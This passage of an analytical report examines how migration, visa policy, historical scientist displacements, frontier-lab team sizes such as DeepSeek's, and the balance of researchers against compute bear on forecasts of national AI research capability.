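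The United States has mostly moved in the opposite direction. From 2018 the government restricted student visas for Chinese citizens and discussed banning Chinese students. That year it also began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to charges against a number of researchers. Many of these cases later collapsed. Pal and colleagues cite research that found a 75 percent increase in departures of scientists of Chinese descent after the campaign began. Sheehan and Zhuang report that in a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

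In June 2020 the US government published a proclamation that suspended entry for certain Chinese students and researchers. Ma and Yang give two likely reasons why more Chinese researchers stay at home, which are visa restrictions like this one and a growing Chinese AI industry that makes it easier for graduates to find jobs there. The timing fits the visa explanation, since a student who could not start an American doctorate in 2020 might well have published at NeurIPS from China by 2022 or 2025. But the industry grew in the same years, and a comparison of three conferences cannot separate the two causes.

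In September 2025 the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee for the H-1B, the main visa that American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. It also proposed fixed time limits for international students, which could stop many from working in the country after they graduate. Arrivals of Indian students had already fallen by 46 percent in a year and arrivals of Chinese students by 26 percent, according to Pal and colleagues.

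Student visas probably matter more to AI than the $100,000 fee does. ITIF's *The United States Should Retain International Graduates to Meet Demand for STEM* (2025) notes that non-citizens have earned most of the AI-relevant doctorates in the United States and, in recent years, 40 to 60 percent of the master's degrees. A large AI company can pay the fee for a researcher it badly wants, but a university or a small start-up may not be able to. Of the 87 Chinese researchers who stayed in the United States, 40 are professors. ITIF's *China Welcomes STEM Talent While the United States Pushes It Away* (2025) warns that current policies give foreign doctorate holders reasons to leave, and recommends faster permanent residency for them.

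Most of the figures are too old to show the effect of the fee. Researchers submitted their NeurIPS 2025 papers in the spring of that year, Pal and colleagues' data end in September, and the newest official stay rates are for February 2023. BCG's count covers only about three months after the announcement.

### What migration does to a forecast

Migration in either direction can make graduate counts misleading. China's figures for bachelor's degrees include the 87 researchers who stayed in the United States, where their work adds to American capability. Yang Zhilin's doctorate is in the American figures, but his company is one of China's leading model developers.

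Changes in retention can matter as much as changes in training. The share of elite researchers working in China rose from 27 to 41 percent between 2022 and 2025. This share is roughly China's share of first degrees multiplied by its retention rate, plus a small contribution from foreigners. Both factors rose, and each accounts for about half of the increase. Someone who correctly forecast how many elite researchers China would train by 2025, but assumed that the 2022 retention rate would continue, would not have predicted that China would overtake the United States.

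The table shows how the Chinese and US shares of NeurIPS 2025 authors would change with China's retention rate. It assumes that China trained the same number of researchers in each case and that a change in retention only moves researchers between China and the United States.

| China's retention rate | Authors working in China | Authors working in the US |
|---|---|---|
| 57% (China in 2022) | 34% | 41% |
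| 69% (actual) | 41% | 34% |
| 77% (South Korea in 2025) | 45% | 30% |
| 89% (United States in 2025) | 52% | 23% |

At the 2022 rate, the two countries would almost exactly swap shares. The American share would actually rise by less, because some researchers who leave China go to other countries, but the United States would still be narrowly ahead even if none of the additional researchers who left China went there.

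Retention can also change faster than training. A first-year student takes a decade or more to become an experienced researcher, but in three years China's retention rate rose by 12 points and American net flow fell by about nine-tenths. Forecasters can estimate the number of doctorates in 2030 from students already enrolled, but they have no similar early data on where those people will work.

Experts have struggled to predict migration even a few months ahead. In April 2025, Zeki Data's *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* predicted that within the year the United States would stop being the destination of choice for top AI talent, and that India would change from a provider of such talent to a consumer. Of the 21 countries in Zeki's own data for 2025, the United States had the largest net gain and India the largest net loss.

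## What sudden moves of scientists did to research

Migration changes where researchers work, but a forecaster also needs to know whether capability moves with them. Simply comparing countries or firms cannot settle this, because the cause may run in either direction. Good laboratories attract good researchers, and rich countries can afford both. For example, American firms that employ people on H-1B visas grow faster, patent more and pay higher salaries than other firms. But *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2022) compared firms that won and lost visa lotteries and found that the winners neither grew faster nor patented more, because firms that hire through the programme were already different from other firms.

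A sudden outside event gets around this problem if it moves scientists for reasons unrelated to how well their research was going. A political purge qualifies, and so does a lottery. Economists then compare the people, fields or firms that the event hit hard with those it hardly touched:

effect = (change where many scientists moved) − (change where few moved)

The subtraction removes anything that changed research everywhere, such as a boom, and any benefit the event brought to both groups. These studies are therefore better at showing which fields or firms gained than how much a whole country gained, which is what a forecaster wants to know.

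### The scientists Germany dismissed

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. Some departments lost many people and others none, depending on whom they happened to employ. In the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed some university buildings and missed others. The economist Fabian Waldinger (2016) used both events in *Bombs, brains, and science* to compare the value of people and facilities.

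In "Bombs, Brains, and Science", Fabian Waldinger compared the effects of Nazi dismissals of scientists and Allied bombing of facilities on university science departments in Germany and Austria. He estimated that losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and that the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10 percent of its facilities reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the reduction did not persist. Universities could rebuild after the war, but many of the dismissed scientists had made careers elsewhere.

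Losing star scientists did the most damage. A headcount would not have shown this, because it falls by one whether a department loses its best professor or an average lecturer.

Doctoral students did worse because their eminent supervisors left Germany, but colleagues of the departed stars were as productive as before, according to two earlier studies by Waldinger summarised in Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*. The departments' output therefore probably fell because they could not replace the departed scientists with equally good ones, not because the remaining professors did worse work. However, Azoulay, Zivin and Wang found in 2010 that the co-authors of star scientists became much less productive after the stars died.

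### The chemists who reached the United States

Many of the dismissed scientists emigrated to the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) measured what American chemistry gained from them. Chemical inventions are unusually well suited to patents, Moser explained, while physics research was often secret (*Jews who fled Nazis revolutionized US science, Stanford economist says*, 2014). A study of patents would therefore miss most of the émigré physicists' work, including their work on the atomic bomb.

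*German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a study of American patents from 1920 to 1970 in 166 classes of chemical invention. The study compared patenting by US inventors in the émigrés' research fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patenting in the émigré fields rose by 31 percent relative to the others, and it stayed high into the 1950s.

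The émigrés may have moved into fields that were about to grow in the United States anyway, which would make their effect look larger than it was. Moser and colleagues therefore also predicted the émigré fields from the subjects that dismissed chemists had worked on in Germany before 1933, because American demand in the late 1930s could not have influenced those earlier choices. The estimates still showed a substantial increase.

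Records of more than 500,000 US inventors show that the increase came from new researchers whom the émigrés attracted to their fields, not from higher productivity among inventors already working there. A tracker that counted only the arrivals would have missed most of the émigrés' influence.

Some of these new researchers might otherwise have patented in other branches of chemistry, in which case the country as a whole gained less than 31 percent. If the émigré fields and the comparison fields each started with 1,000 patents, and inventors responsible for 134 patents in the comparison fields switched to the émigré fields, the totals would become 1,134 and 866, a gap of 31 percent with no additional invention. The national gain was probably larger than zero, because some of the new researchers must have been young people choosing their first field, but the study cannot show how large it was.

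### The mathematicians who left the Soviet Union

The collapse of the Soviet Union is a better test of whether newcomers add to local research or displace it. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely apart from the West for decades. In 1936 a press campaign attacked the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin for saving his best results for foreign journals, and his colleagues then began to publish almost entirely in Russian. The two groups came to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers for every American one on integral equations, but only 0.06 for every American one in statistics.

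More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the collapse, 336 of them to the United States. Borjas and Doran measured how exposed each of 29,392 American mathematicians was to this influx. One of their three measures is an index of similarity:

similarity = 1 − ½ × Σ |*a*ⱼ − *s*ⱼ|

Here *a*ⱼ is the share of the American's papers in field *j* before 1990, and *s*ⱼ is the share of all Soviet papers in that field. The index is 1 if the American spread papers across fields exactly as Soviet mathematicians did, and 0 if their fields did not overlap. Borjas and Doran used publication records up to 1991 to predict how many papers each group of Americans would write in the 1990s. The table compares these predictions with actual papers per year from 1992 to 1999.

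| Group | Predicted | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with the most Soviet-like work (top quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 | −1,047 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 | +87 |
| Americans with the least Soviet-like work (bottom quarter) | 901 | 1,253 | +353 |
| All Americans | 9,482 | 8,875 | −607 |
| Soviet émigrés | none | 371 | +371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,245 | −236 |

The American mathematicians whose fields overlapped most with Soviet research wrote about a fifth fewer papers than predicted. The Soviet émigrés' papers roughly made up for the loss, so the total did not differ significantly from the prediction. Borjas and Doran also estimate a loss of about a third of the average American's output, but that estimate compares a mathematician whose fields matched the Soviet pattern perfectly with one whose fields were unrelated to it. Few Americans were close to a perfect match. Among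 American doctoral supervisors, the average correlation with Soviet research was about 0.09, which implies a loss of 0.2 papers over 17 years.

The table also gives a reason for caution about the method. The least exposed Americans wrote 39 percent more papers than predicted, which the arrival of the émigrés is unlikely to explain. If fields such as statistics were growing in the 1990s for other reasons, Soviet competition did not cause all of the gap between the groups.

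There is good evidence, though, that the émigrés displaced some American mathematicians. PhD-granting departments had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and only 6,147 four years later, and the number fell at the 82 leading institutions. Eastern Europeans and former Soviet citizens took 13 percent of new faculty jobs in 1991–92, and unemployment among new American mathematics PhDs reached 12 percent. Americans whose work resembled Soviet research were also more likely to change institutions, especially if they had started publishing after 1980.

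Students of the émigrés later published about 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, but they made up only 3 percent of new PhDs. Students of Americans whose research resembled Soviet work did worse after 1992. Borjas and Doran estimate that the émigrés' teaching raised the average new PhD's output by 0.007 papers a year, while the weaker position of American supervisors lowered it by 0.038.

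The estimate for 1992 to 2008 is more favourable to the newcomers. Americans wrote about 149 fewer papers a year than they would have without the influx, while the émigrés wrote 433. The total was therefore 284 papers higher, or about 4 percent, which could be chance. The margin of error is also wide enough that the émigrés might have displaced nobody, a possibility the data for the 1990s rule out. But individual Americans didn't recover. The estimated yearly loss from full overlap on the similarity index grew from about one paper in the 1990s to almost two after 2000.

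### What a few people can be worth

In the same data, a headcount greatly understates the loss of talent. The 1,051 émigrés to all countries made up 8.6 percent of Soviet mathematicians. Multiplying the group averages that Borjas and Doran report by the size of each group shows that the émigrés wrote about 15 percent of Soviet papers from 1978 to 1991 and received about 30 percent of the citations to those papers.

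The émigrés' 30 percent advantage is probably an overestimate. Borjas and Doran could only identify émigrés who kept publishing after 1992, which excludes those who gave up research, and Western mathematicians may have cited the émigrés' earlier papers more after meeting them. Even so, a headcount would be accurate only if these two problems explained most of the advantage.

In the United States, 336 arrivals increased the number of mathematicians by about 1 percent but wrote more than 4 percent of the papers between 1992 and 1999. Output among the Americans was also uneven. The typical American mathematician in the sample published one paper between 1992 and 2008, while the average was 6.8. In such a group, adding one of the most productive members raises total output far more than adding an ordinary one. Elite counts deal with part of this problem by excluding most people, but they still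 give every NeurIPS author the same weight.

### American visa limits

The most recent shocks came from changes to US visa rules and involved computing, which is closer to AI than chemistry is. Congress raised the yearly cap on new H-1B visas from 65,000 to 115,000 in 1999 and to 195,000 in 2001, then let it return to 65,000 in 2004. In a 2010 study, William Kerr and William Lincoln found that when the cap rose, patenting rose in the cities that relied most on H-1B workers.

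Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Effects of H-1B Immigration on the U.S. Economy*, compared industries by their exposure to higher visa caps. To measure exposure, they divided the 490,000 added visas among industries according to past demand and calculated each industry's portion as a percentage of its workforce. They then compared the most exposed industries, especially computer systems design, with a weighted mix of others that had grown similarly until 2000. The visas had no direct effect on patenting. In the regions that relied most on H-1B workers, most of the growth in patents came from industries that hired almost none of them.

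Abramitzky and colleagues estimate that incomes did rise in the long run, by about 15 percent for American-born workers outside STEM occupations in computer systems design. They conclude that the visa holders helped firms do skilled work more efficiently without producing more patentable inventions. If so, the visa holders mattered more for spreading technology than for inventing it. The income estimate is somewhat uncertain because, in a trial run, the matching method removed only about half of the bias from differences in earlier growth. Patents also miss many software improvements.

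Lotteries avoid the matching problem because chance decides who wins. In fiscal years 2006 and 2007 the government accepted applications in order of arrival, and held a lottery only for those that arrived on the day the cap was reached. No firm could know in advance which day that would be. Doran and colleagues studied 2,750 firms that entered, with 7,243 applications between them. Since a firm with many applications would expect to win more visas, they used only the part of each result that was down to luck:

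chance wins = visas won − (share of all applications that won × applications the firm submitted)

A firm that submitted four applications in a visa lottery where half won would expect two visas, so if it received three, one was a chance win. Each additional win displaced about 1.5 other workers at the firm, though one-for-one replacement is also consistent with the data. Among firms with up to ten employees, a win raised patenting by an estimated 0.026 percent over the following years, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.47 percent. The lotteries were less informative about large firms, where most patenting happens. Doran and colleagues also used other methods, which rely on stronger assumptions, and found no increase among firms that had patented before.

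Other economists have reached different conclusions. *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers* (2024) studied the 2007 lottery and found no net displacement of American-born graduates. The winning firms were more likely to survive, and their young graduate employees earned 4 to 5 percent more, according to a summary by ITIF (2024). The government kept no record of the firms that lost in 2007, so Doran and colleagues reconstructed the losers from earlier paperwork and, on that basis, estimated that each visa displaced about three-quarters of a worker. Some lottery results also show more patents at start-ups that won a larger share of their applications.

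These lotteries are a poor guide to what would happen if the United States lost elite AI researchers. Most applications from firms were for "systems analysis and programming", and Doran and colleagues found that the salaries resembled those of computer support staff more than those of software engineers. The pay evidence is disputed, and Clemens (2026), in *Immigrant-Native Wage Gaps and Immigration Tariffs*, argues that the estimated wage penalty used to justify the $100,000 visa charge of 2025 is substantially biased. The lotteries also left out many of the foreign scientists who do research, because universities and non-profit research organisations are exempt from the cap.

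The effect on one firm also differs from the effect on the country. If a winning firm hires a foreign programmer instead of an American one, its headcount stays the same, but the American may take a job elsewhere, which gives the country one more programmer. Doran and colleagues did not estimate these wider effects. Firms that cannot get visas may also move the work abroad. The economist Britta Glennon has studied how restrictions on the H-1B lead American multinationals to hire more people at their foreign offices. Those workers are missing from a count of people in the United States but still work for an American company, so a tracker that assigns workers by company headquarters would show no loss.

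### Applying the results to AI

The émigré chemists drew people into their fields, while the Soviet mathematicians largely took places that Americans would otherwise have held. This is possibly because mathematics departments added few posts, whereas chemical companies could hire more inventors if new ideas were profitable. AI has had plenty of room to grow, since NeurIPS has expanded quickly and companies have competed hard for staff. A foreign AI researcher who arrives today therefore probably displaces fewer people than a Soviet mathematician did in 1992.

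Compute could still limit how much a new researcher adds. If a laboratory hires someone without buying more chips, each researcher has fewer chips for experiments, and part of the newcomer's output comes at the expense of colleagues. If the laboratory can expand its compute as it hires, the chemists are the better comparison.

Waldinger's finding that facilities mattered less than people is also harder to apply to AI. German scientists in the 1930s used far less expensive equipment than many scientists do now. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) describes a study of fires, floods and explosions at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment published substantially less, and the decline persisted. AI chips are more like that equipment than like a lecture hall, although a laboratory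 that loses some of its chips can often rent others.

Soviet mathematics shows how talented people adapt to a lack of equipment. The state spent relatively little on fields that required experiments or machines, and Soviet mathematicians wrote far less about computer science than Americans did. The number of mathematicians would have predicted Soviet strength in differential equations reasonably well but strength in computing poorly. A count of AI researchers may be similarly misleading in a country short of chips.

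American publishers and scientific societies had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, but American mathematicians paid them little attention. After 1990, when American and Soviet mathematicians could meet, the share of American citations that went to older Soviet papers rose by about 40 percent relative to its earlier trend. Personal contact mattered even for work that anyone could have read. In one respect a single move may matter more in AI than it did in mathematics, because leading AI companies keep many of their methods secret and a researcher who changes employers or countries may bring knowledge that is not in any journal.

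## The teams behind frontier models

Frontier models are built by teams of a few hundred to a few thousand people, while graduate statistics cover millions. Developers often list everyone who worked on a model in the paper that describes it, so outsiders can count them. Researchers have also used DeepSeek's lists to find out where its team members were educated.

### How many people build a frontier model

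Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, counted the people named on five DeepSeek papers and on OpenAI's o1 safety report. *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists a larger team, and its bibliography names 98 people credited on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 paper before the list breaks off at the surname Wang. Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers* covers Google's Gemini 2.5.

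| Model | Date | People listed | Of these, in research and engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | January 2024 | 86 | not given |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 156 | 107 |
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | 265 | not given |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 197 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 194 | not given |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | at least 98 | not given |
| Gemini 2.5 | July 2025 | 3,295 | not given |
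| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 483 | not given |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | 318 | 270 |

Google's list of names for Gemini is seventeen times as long as DeepSeek-V3's, but the team may not have been seventeen times as large, because companies differ in how freely they give credit. The order of names on Google's list doesn't show who did most of the work either, because the initials of the first 43 spell out a joke. DeepSeek's lists are more useful because several separate researchers and engineers from business staff and data labelers.

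DeepSeek-V4 had 270 researchers and engineers, one for every 13,000 people who earned a STEM degree in China in 2020. Even Google's 3,295 authors equal 0.4 percent of American STEM graduates that year.

This small team's model came close to the best American models of the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, DeepSeek-V4 scored 37.7 percent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4 percent. On SWE Pro, a test of software engineering, DeepSeek-V4 scored 55.4 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 57.7 percent. But a team that follows others can use methods they have already worked out, so it may need fewer people than one that has to discover them.

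DeepSeek's team is growing fast. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in September, again lists the team alphabetically by first name. From Anyi Xu to Hui Zeng, about the first fifth of the V4 list, the number of researchers and engineers rose from 50 to 83. If the rest of the list grew at the same rate, the team had about 450 people. Some of the growth may come from crediting people more generously. Few people left. Of the 45 in that stretch whom the V4 list had not already marked as departed, 42 were still there.

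AI companies are larger than the teams listed on their papers. Kabir (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that the bill came to $107,000 per worker each month, which implies about 5,300 staff (1.7 billion ÷ 3 ÷ 107,000). Anthropic had 300 in 2023, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Hiring 5,000 people in three years is hard for a company, but 5,000 is a tiny number for a country with 820,000 STEM graduates a year.

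Pasricha's figures also allow a small test of headcount as a predictor. Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, had 275 employees in 2023, almost as many as Anthropic, but Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion and Cohere $435 million. Anthropic's models are now among the most capable in the world and Cohere's are not, so funding would have predicted which company did better more accurately than headcount. This compares only two companies, and investors may have given Anthropic more because they thought its people were better.

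### The careers of DeepSeek's researchers

Zegart and Johnston wanted to know where the people behind DeepSeek's models had trained. They worked as follows:

1. They collected the names on DeepSeek's five main papers from January 2024 to January 2025, 223 people in all.
2. They looked up each person in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications, and found profiles for 211.
3. They took from each profile the institutions that the person had given on publications since 1989. These were available for 201 people.
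4. They put the institutions in date order to get a career path, such as China, then the United States, then China.

In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by the same two researchers, which added the papers on DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. In both studies, "Key Team" means the people named on every paper.

| | April 2025 study | June 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
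| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| At a US institution at some point | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Key Team | 31 | 31 |
| Key Team members only ever at Chinese institutions | 14 of 28 known | 10 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

More than half of the authors with known careers had never left Chinese institutions. According to the update, 70.3 percent of those who had worked or studied in more than one country ended up in China. In the 2025 study, 31 of the 49 people with American experience had spent just one year in the United States. Nine had stayed five years or longer, and only three of those still had an American affiliation. The update found 13 people who had stayed that long, and most of them had also gone back.

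The update describes most of its findings as sharper than a year earlier, but the share of authors who had been only at Chinese institutions fell slightly and the share with American experience rose. The median citation count nearly tripled, partly because other researchers quickly cited DeepSeek's 2025 papers.

The 31 people in the 2026 Key Team cannot be the same 31 as in 2025. Anyone on all seven papers must also be on the first five, so the group can only shrink. Fuli Luo was in the 2025 Key Team but is not on the V4 list, which marks three other members (Bingxuan Wang, Chong Ruan and Daya Guo) as departed, leaving 27 of the original 31 at DeepSeek in 2026. The update probably matched names differently from the 2025 study. It also gives the Key Team's earlier median as roughly 700 citations, while the 2025 study put it at 501.

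### Errors in the career records

The catalogue seems to confuse some DeepSeek staff with other people. Of the 65 American institutions in the 2025 careers, about a dozen are hospitals, medical centres or drug companies, including Pfizer and Boston Children's Hospital. Two others, Creative Commons (which issues copyright licences) and ORCID (which issues identification numbers to researchers), are unlikely employers of someone who trains language models.

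Many Chinese people share a name when it is written in Latin letters, so a catalogue can merge their publications into one profile. The 2025 study lists several spells in the United States for DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, although he studied in Hangzhou and ran an investment fund there. It also lists more than a decade at Stony Brook University in New York for a DeepSeek author called Minghua Zhang, but an atmospheric scientist of the same name has long worked there.

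The catalogue can also omit a person's current job. Zegart and Johnston found four authors who appeared never to have studied, trained or worked in China. All four are among the researchers and engineers on the V4 list, so they have worked for a company based in Hangzhou.

These errors push the results in different directions. Confusing someone with a namesake abroad gives them foreign experience they never had, which makes DeepSeek's staff look less home-grown than they are. But someone who took a master's degree in California and published nothing there would count as never having left China. The update also lacks affiliations for 85 of its 356 authors. The home-grown share would be 65 percent if all of them had spent their careers in China and 41 percent if none had.

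Of the V3 paper's 197 authors, 47 worked only on data annotation or in business and compliance roles. Counting them as AI researchers overstates how many researchers China's universities supplied to DeepSeek, though it matters little for the Key Team, almost all of whom worked in research and engineering.

The most serious problem with the finding that most of the mobile researchers returned is that a study of DeepSeek's staff can include only people who went to work for DeepSeek. It leaves out Chinese researchers who took jobs at Google or Stanford and stayed there, so the 70.3 percent is not the share of Chinese researchers who go home. Sheehan and Zhuang followed Chinese-trained researchers already in the United States and found that most stayed. Both results can be right, but only theirs measures how well the United States keeps the people it trains.

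Zegart and Johnston also used citations to argue that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than press reports had suggested. The median author of OpenAI's o1 report had 338 citations, compared with 501 for DeepSeek's Key Team. The Key Team includes only DeepSeek's 31 most committed people, while the OpenAI figure covers all 265 people on its list. The median for DeepSeek's whole list was 249 citations, lower than OpenAI's, but the DeepSeek authors had published more papers (a median of 24 against 16), so the two teams look roughly similar in experience.

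### A deep pool or a selected few

Zegart and Johnston conclude that China now trains frontier researchers without help from American universities. In Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI’s Talent Base* (2025), they call DeepSeek's success an early warning that America's talent advantage is shrinking and that export controls and compute spending cannot fully solve the problem. The 2026 update makes the stronger claim that China produces such researchers "at an unprecedented scale".

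The rosters are good evidence that people trained entirely in China can build a near-frontier model. Even with some records missing, at least 145 of DeepSeek's authors seem to have trained only there. American visa limits would therefore not stop China from staffing a frontier lab. DeepSeek also added people quickly in 2026 and lost few, which suggests that it had no great trouble hiring.

The evidence on scale is much weaker. The studies cover one company, which Zegart and Johnston chose because it had succeeded. A few hundred people could come from a small number of excellent departments, whatever the other three million graduates learned. The careers in the 2025 study give some support to this explanation, with 53 authors linked to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes, 21 to Peking University and 16 to Tsinghua.

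A calculation shows how much a large pool helps a small team. Suppose that ability is normally distributed, that Chinese and American graduates are equally able on average, and that employers can pick the best *n* people from a pool of *N*. The weakest person they hire is then this many standard deviations above the average:

bar = Φ⁻¹(1 − *n*/*N*)

The table applies this to CSET's graduate totals for 2020. It uses 270 people to represent a lab like DeepSeek, 10,000 for a whole frontier industry and 500,000 for spreading AI through the economy.

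| People needed | Bar with 3.57 million graduates (China) | Bar with 820,000 graduates (US) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 | 3.79 | 3.41 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 2.77 | 2.25 | 0.52 |
| 500,000 | 1.08 | −0.28 | 1.36 |

If a lab could hire the best 270 people in its country, China's advantage in graduates would raise the ability cutoff by only 0.38 standard deviations, less than half the gap between American and Chinese students on the computer science exam. No employer can identify those 270 people, so the gain is smaller in practice, about 0.19 standard deviations if hiring tests have a correlation of 0.5 with research ability. China's larger pool matters far more when a country needs half a million people, because American employers would have to hire people of below-average ability.

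On these assumptions, a country's total number of graduates is a poor predictor of whether it can staff one frontier lab, and a better predictor of whether it can staff hospitals and factories. The total might still matter for frontier models if the very best researchers contribute far more than excellent ones, because a larger pool is more likely to include them.

The make-up of the Key Team is some evidence against the view that a large domestic talent pool is enough. Only 10 of its 31 members in the 2026 update had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, compared with more than half of all authors with known careers. The people closest to the company's models may have had more foreign experience than their colleagues. Errors in the catalogue could also produce this pattern, because people who publish more are more likely to have their profiles merged with someone else's.

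A stronger test would compare DeepSeek with Chinese labs that hired from the same universities and failed. If their staff had similar careers, domestic training would not explain DeepSeek's success. Career data for an American lab would also help, since the o1 comparison covers only publications and citations.

### What labs spend on people and compute

For a 2023 report, CSET surveyed more than 400 AI researchers about how much compute they needed. Overall, the researchers saw a shortage of skilled people as a greater constraint on their work than a shortage of compute. Most of them were not training frontier models, though, and the cost of training those models has since risen greatly.

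The budgets of frontier developers are a more recent sign of what they think they need. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is about $4.5 billion a quarter, compared with $1.7 billion for staff. So people account for about 28 percent of the combined bill:

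staff share = 1.7 ÷ (1.7 + 4.47) ≈ 0.28

This is just below the range of 29 to 49 percent that the Council of Economic Advisers gave for labour at frontier labs. The two measures differ because Anthropic's compute bill includes the cost of serving customers. If half of that bill went on serving customers, staff would make up 43 percent of the remaining spending. The staff bill also covers people who sell and support the product, and it may come from a later quarter than the compute figures.

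Anthropic's staff cost an average of nearly $1.3 million each per year. Companies would not pay that much if ordinary graduates could do the same work, so the high cost suggests a shortage of particular people that a larger graduating class would do little to relieve soon. Anthropic has promised far more money to suppliers of compute than to its staff. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock market filing, puts the compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. That would cover the cost of the present staff, $1.7 billion a quarter, for more than a century.

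DeepSeek became famous for needing little money, but its widely quoted cost of about $6 million for V3 covered only the final training run. Zegart and Johnston report expert estimates closer to half a billion dollars for compute. Divided among V3's 150 researchers and engineers, the smaller figure comes to about $40,000 each and the larger to about $3.3 million. Only the smaller figure makes DeepSeek look like proof that talented people can do without chips.

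The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* argues that DeepSeek lacks the chips to serve V4 to large numbers of customers. It estimates that the United States leads China by seven months and attributes part of that lead to American limits on China's access to compute. It also describes V4 as a product of continued access to American technology. If so, hiring more researchers would not by itself close the gap, although the lead could also reflect the larger American teams.

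Rosters also leave out the work that AI models now do. DeepSeek asked 85 of its developers and researchers who used V4 for everyday programming whether it could be their main coding model, and 52 percent said yes while 39 percent leaned towards yes. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. As companies get further with this, the number of names on a paper will become a worse guide to how much research a team can do.

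## Researchers and computing power

Frontier developers spend more on computing power than on staff, so a forecast based on people alone leaves out the larger part of their budgets. Economists combine the two inputs in a production function, a formula that gives the output to expect from given amounts of each. The usual one for AI research has a constant elasticity of substitution:

research output = [γ × *K*^ρ + (1 − γ) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

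- *K* is the compute used for research.
- *L* is the amount of research labour.
- γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1, which leaves 1 − γ for labour.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other.

If σ is 1, ρ is zero and the formula is undefined, so economists use *K*^γ × *L*^(1 − γ) instead. When σ is above 1, a lab with few chips can largely make up for the shortage with more researchers. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits the whole project. When σ is zero, people and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses.

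Suppose country A has 1 unit of researchers and 1 of compute, and country B has 4 units of researchers and 0.1 of compute. With equal weights, A's output is 1 at any elasticity. B's output depends on σ:

- σ = 2: (0.5 × √0.1 + 0.5 × √4)² = 1.34
- σ = 1: √(0.1 × 4) = 0.63
- σ = 0.5: 1 ÷ (0.5/0.1 + 0.5/4) = 0.20

The same four-to-one lead in researchers puts B a third ahead of A in the first case and 80 percent behind in the last. The two countries are level when σ is about 1.4. The elasticity also determines what B should do next:

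| Elasticity | B's output now | After doubling its researchers | After doubling its compute | Researchers B needs to match A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 2.47 | 1.50 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.38 | no number is enough |

### Two answers from the same labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of this elasticity for frontier AI research. They collected 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A lab that can easily swap people for chips should use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute:

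ln(*K*/*H*) = σ × ln(*w*/*r*) + constant

Here *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of compute. The slope of the line gives σ. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and compute per employee rose steeply. The estimated slope was 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes.

But as models grow, testing an idea on a model of current size takes more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version that replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run (its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training). The price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing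 unless the lab can also run more experiments.

In the example above, B's output would be 1.5 times A's if the elasticity were 2.58. If the elasticity were near zero and both countries trained models of the same size, B's output would be about a tenth of A's.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods:

| Data used | Elasticity with compute | Elasticity with frontier experiments |
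|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
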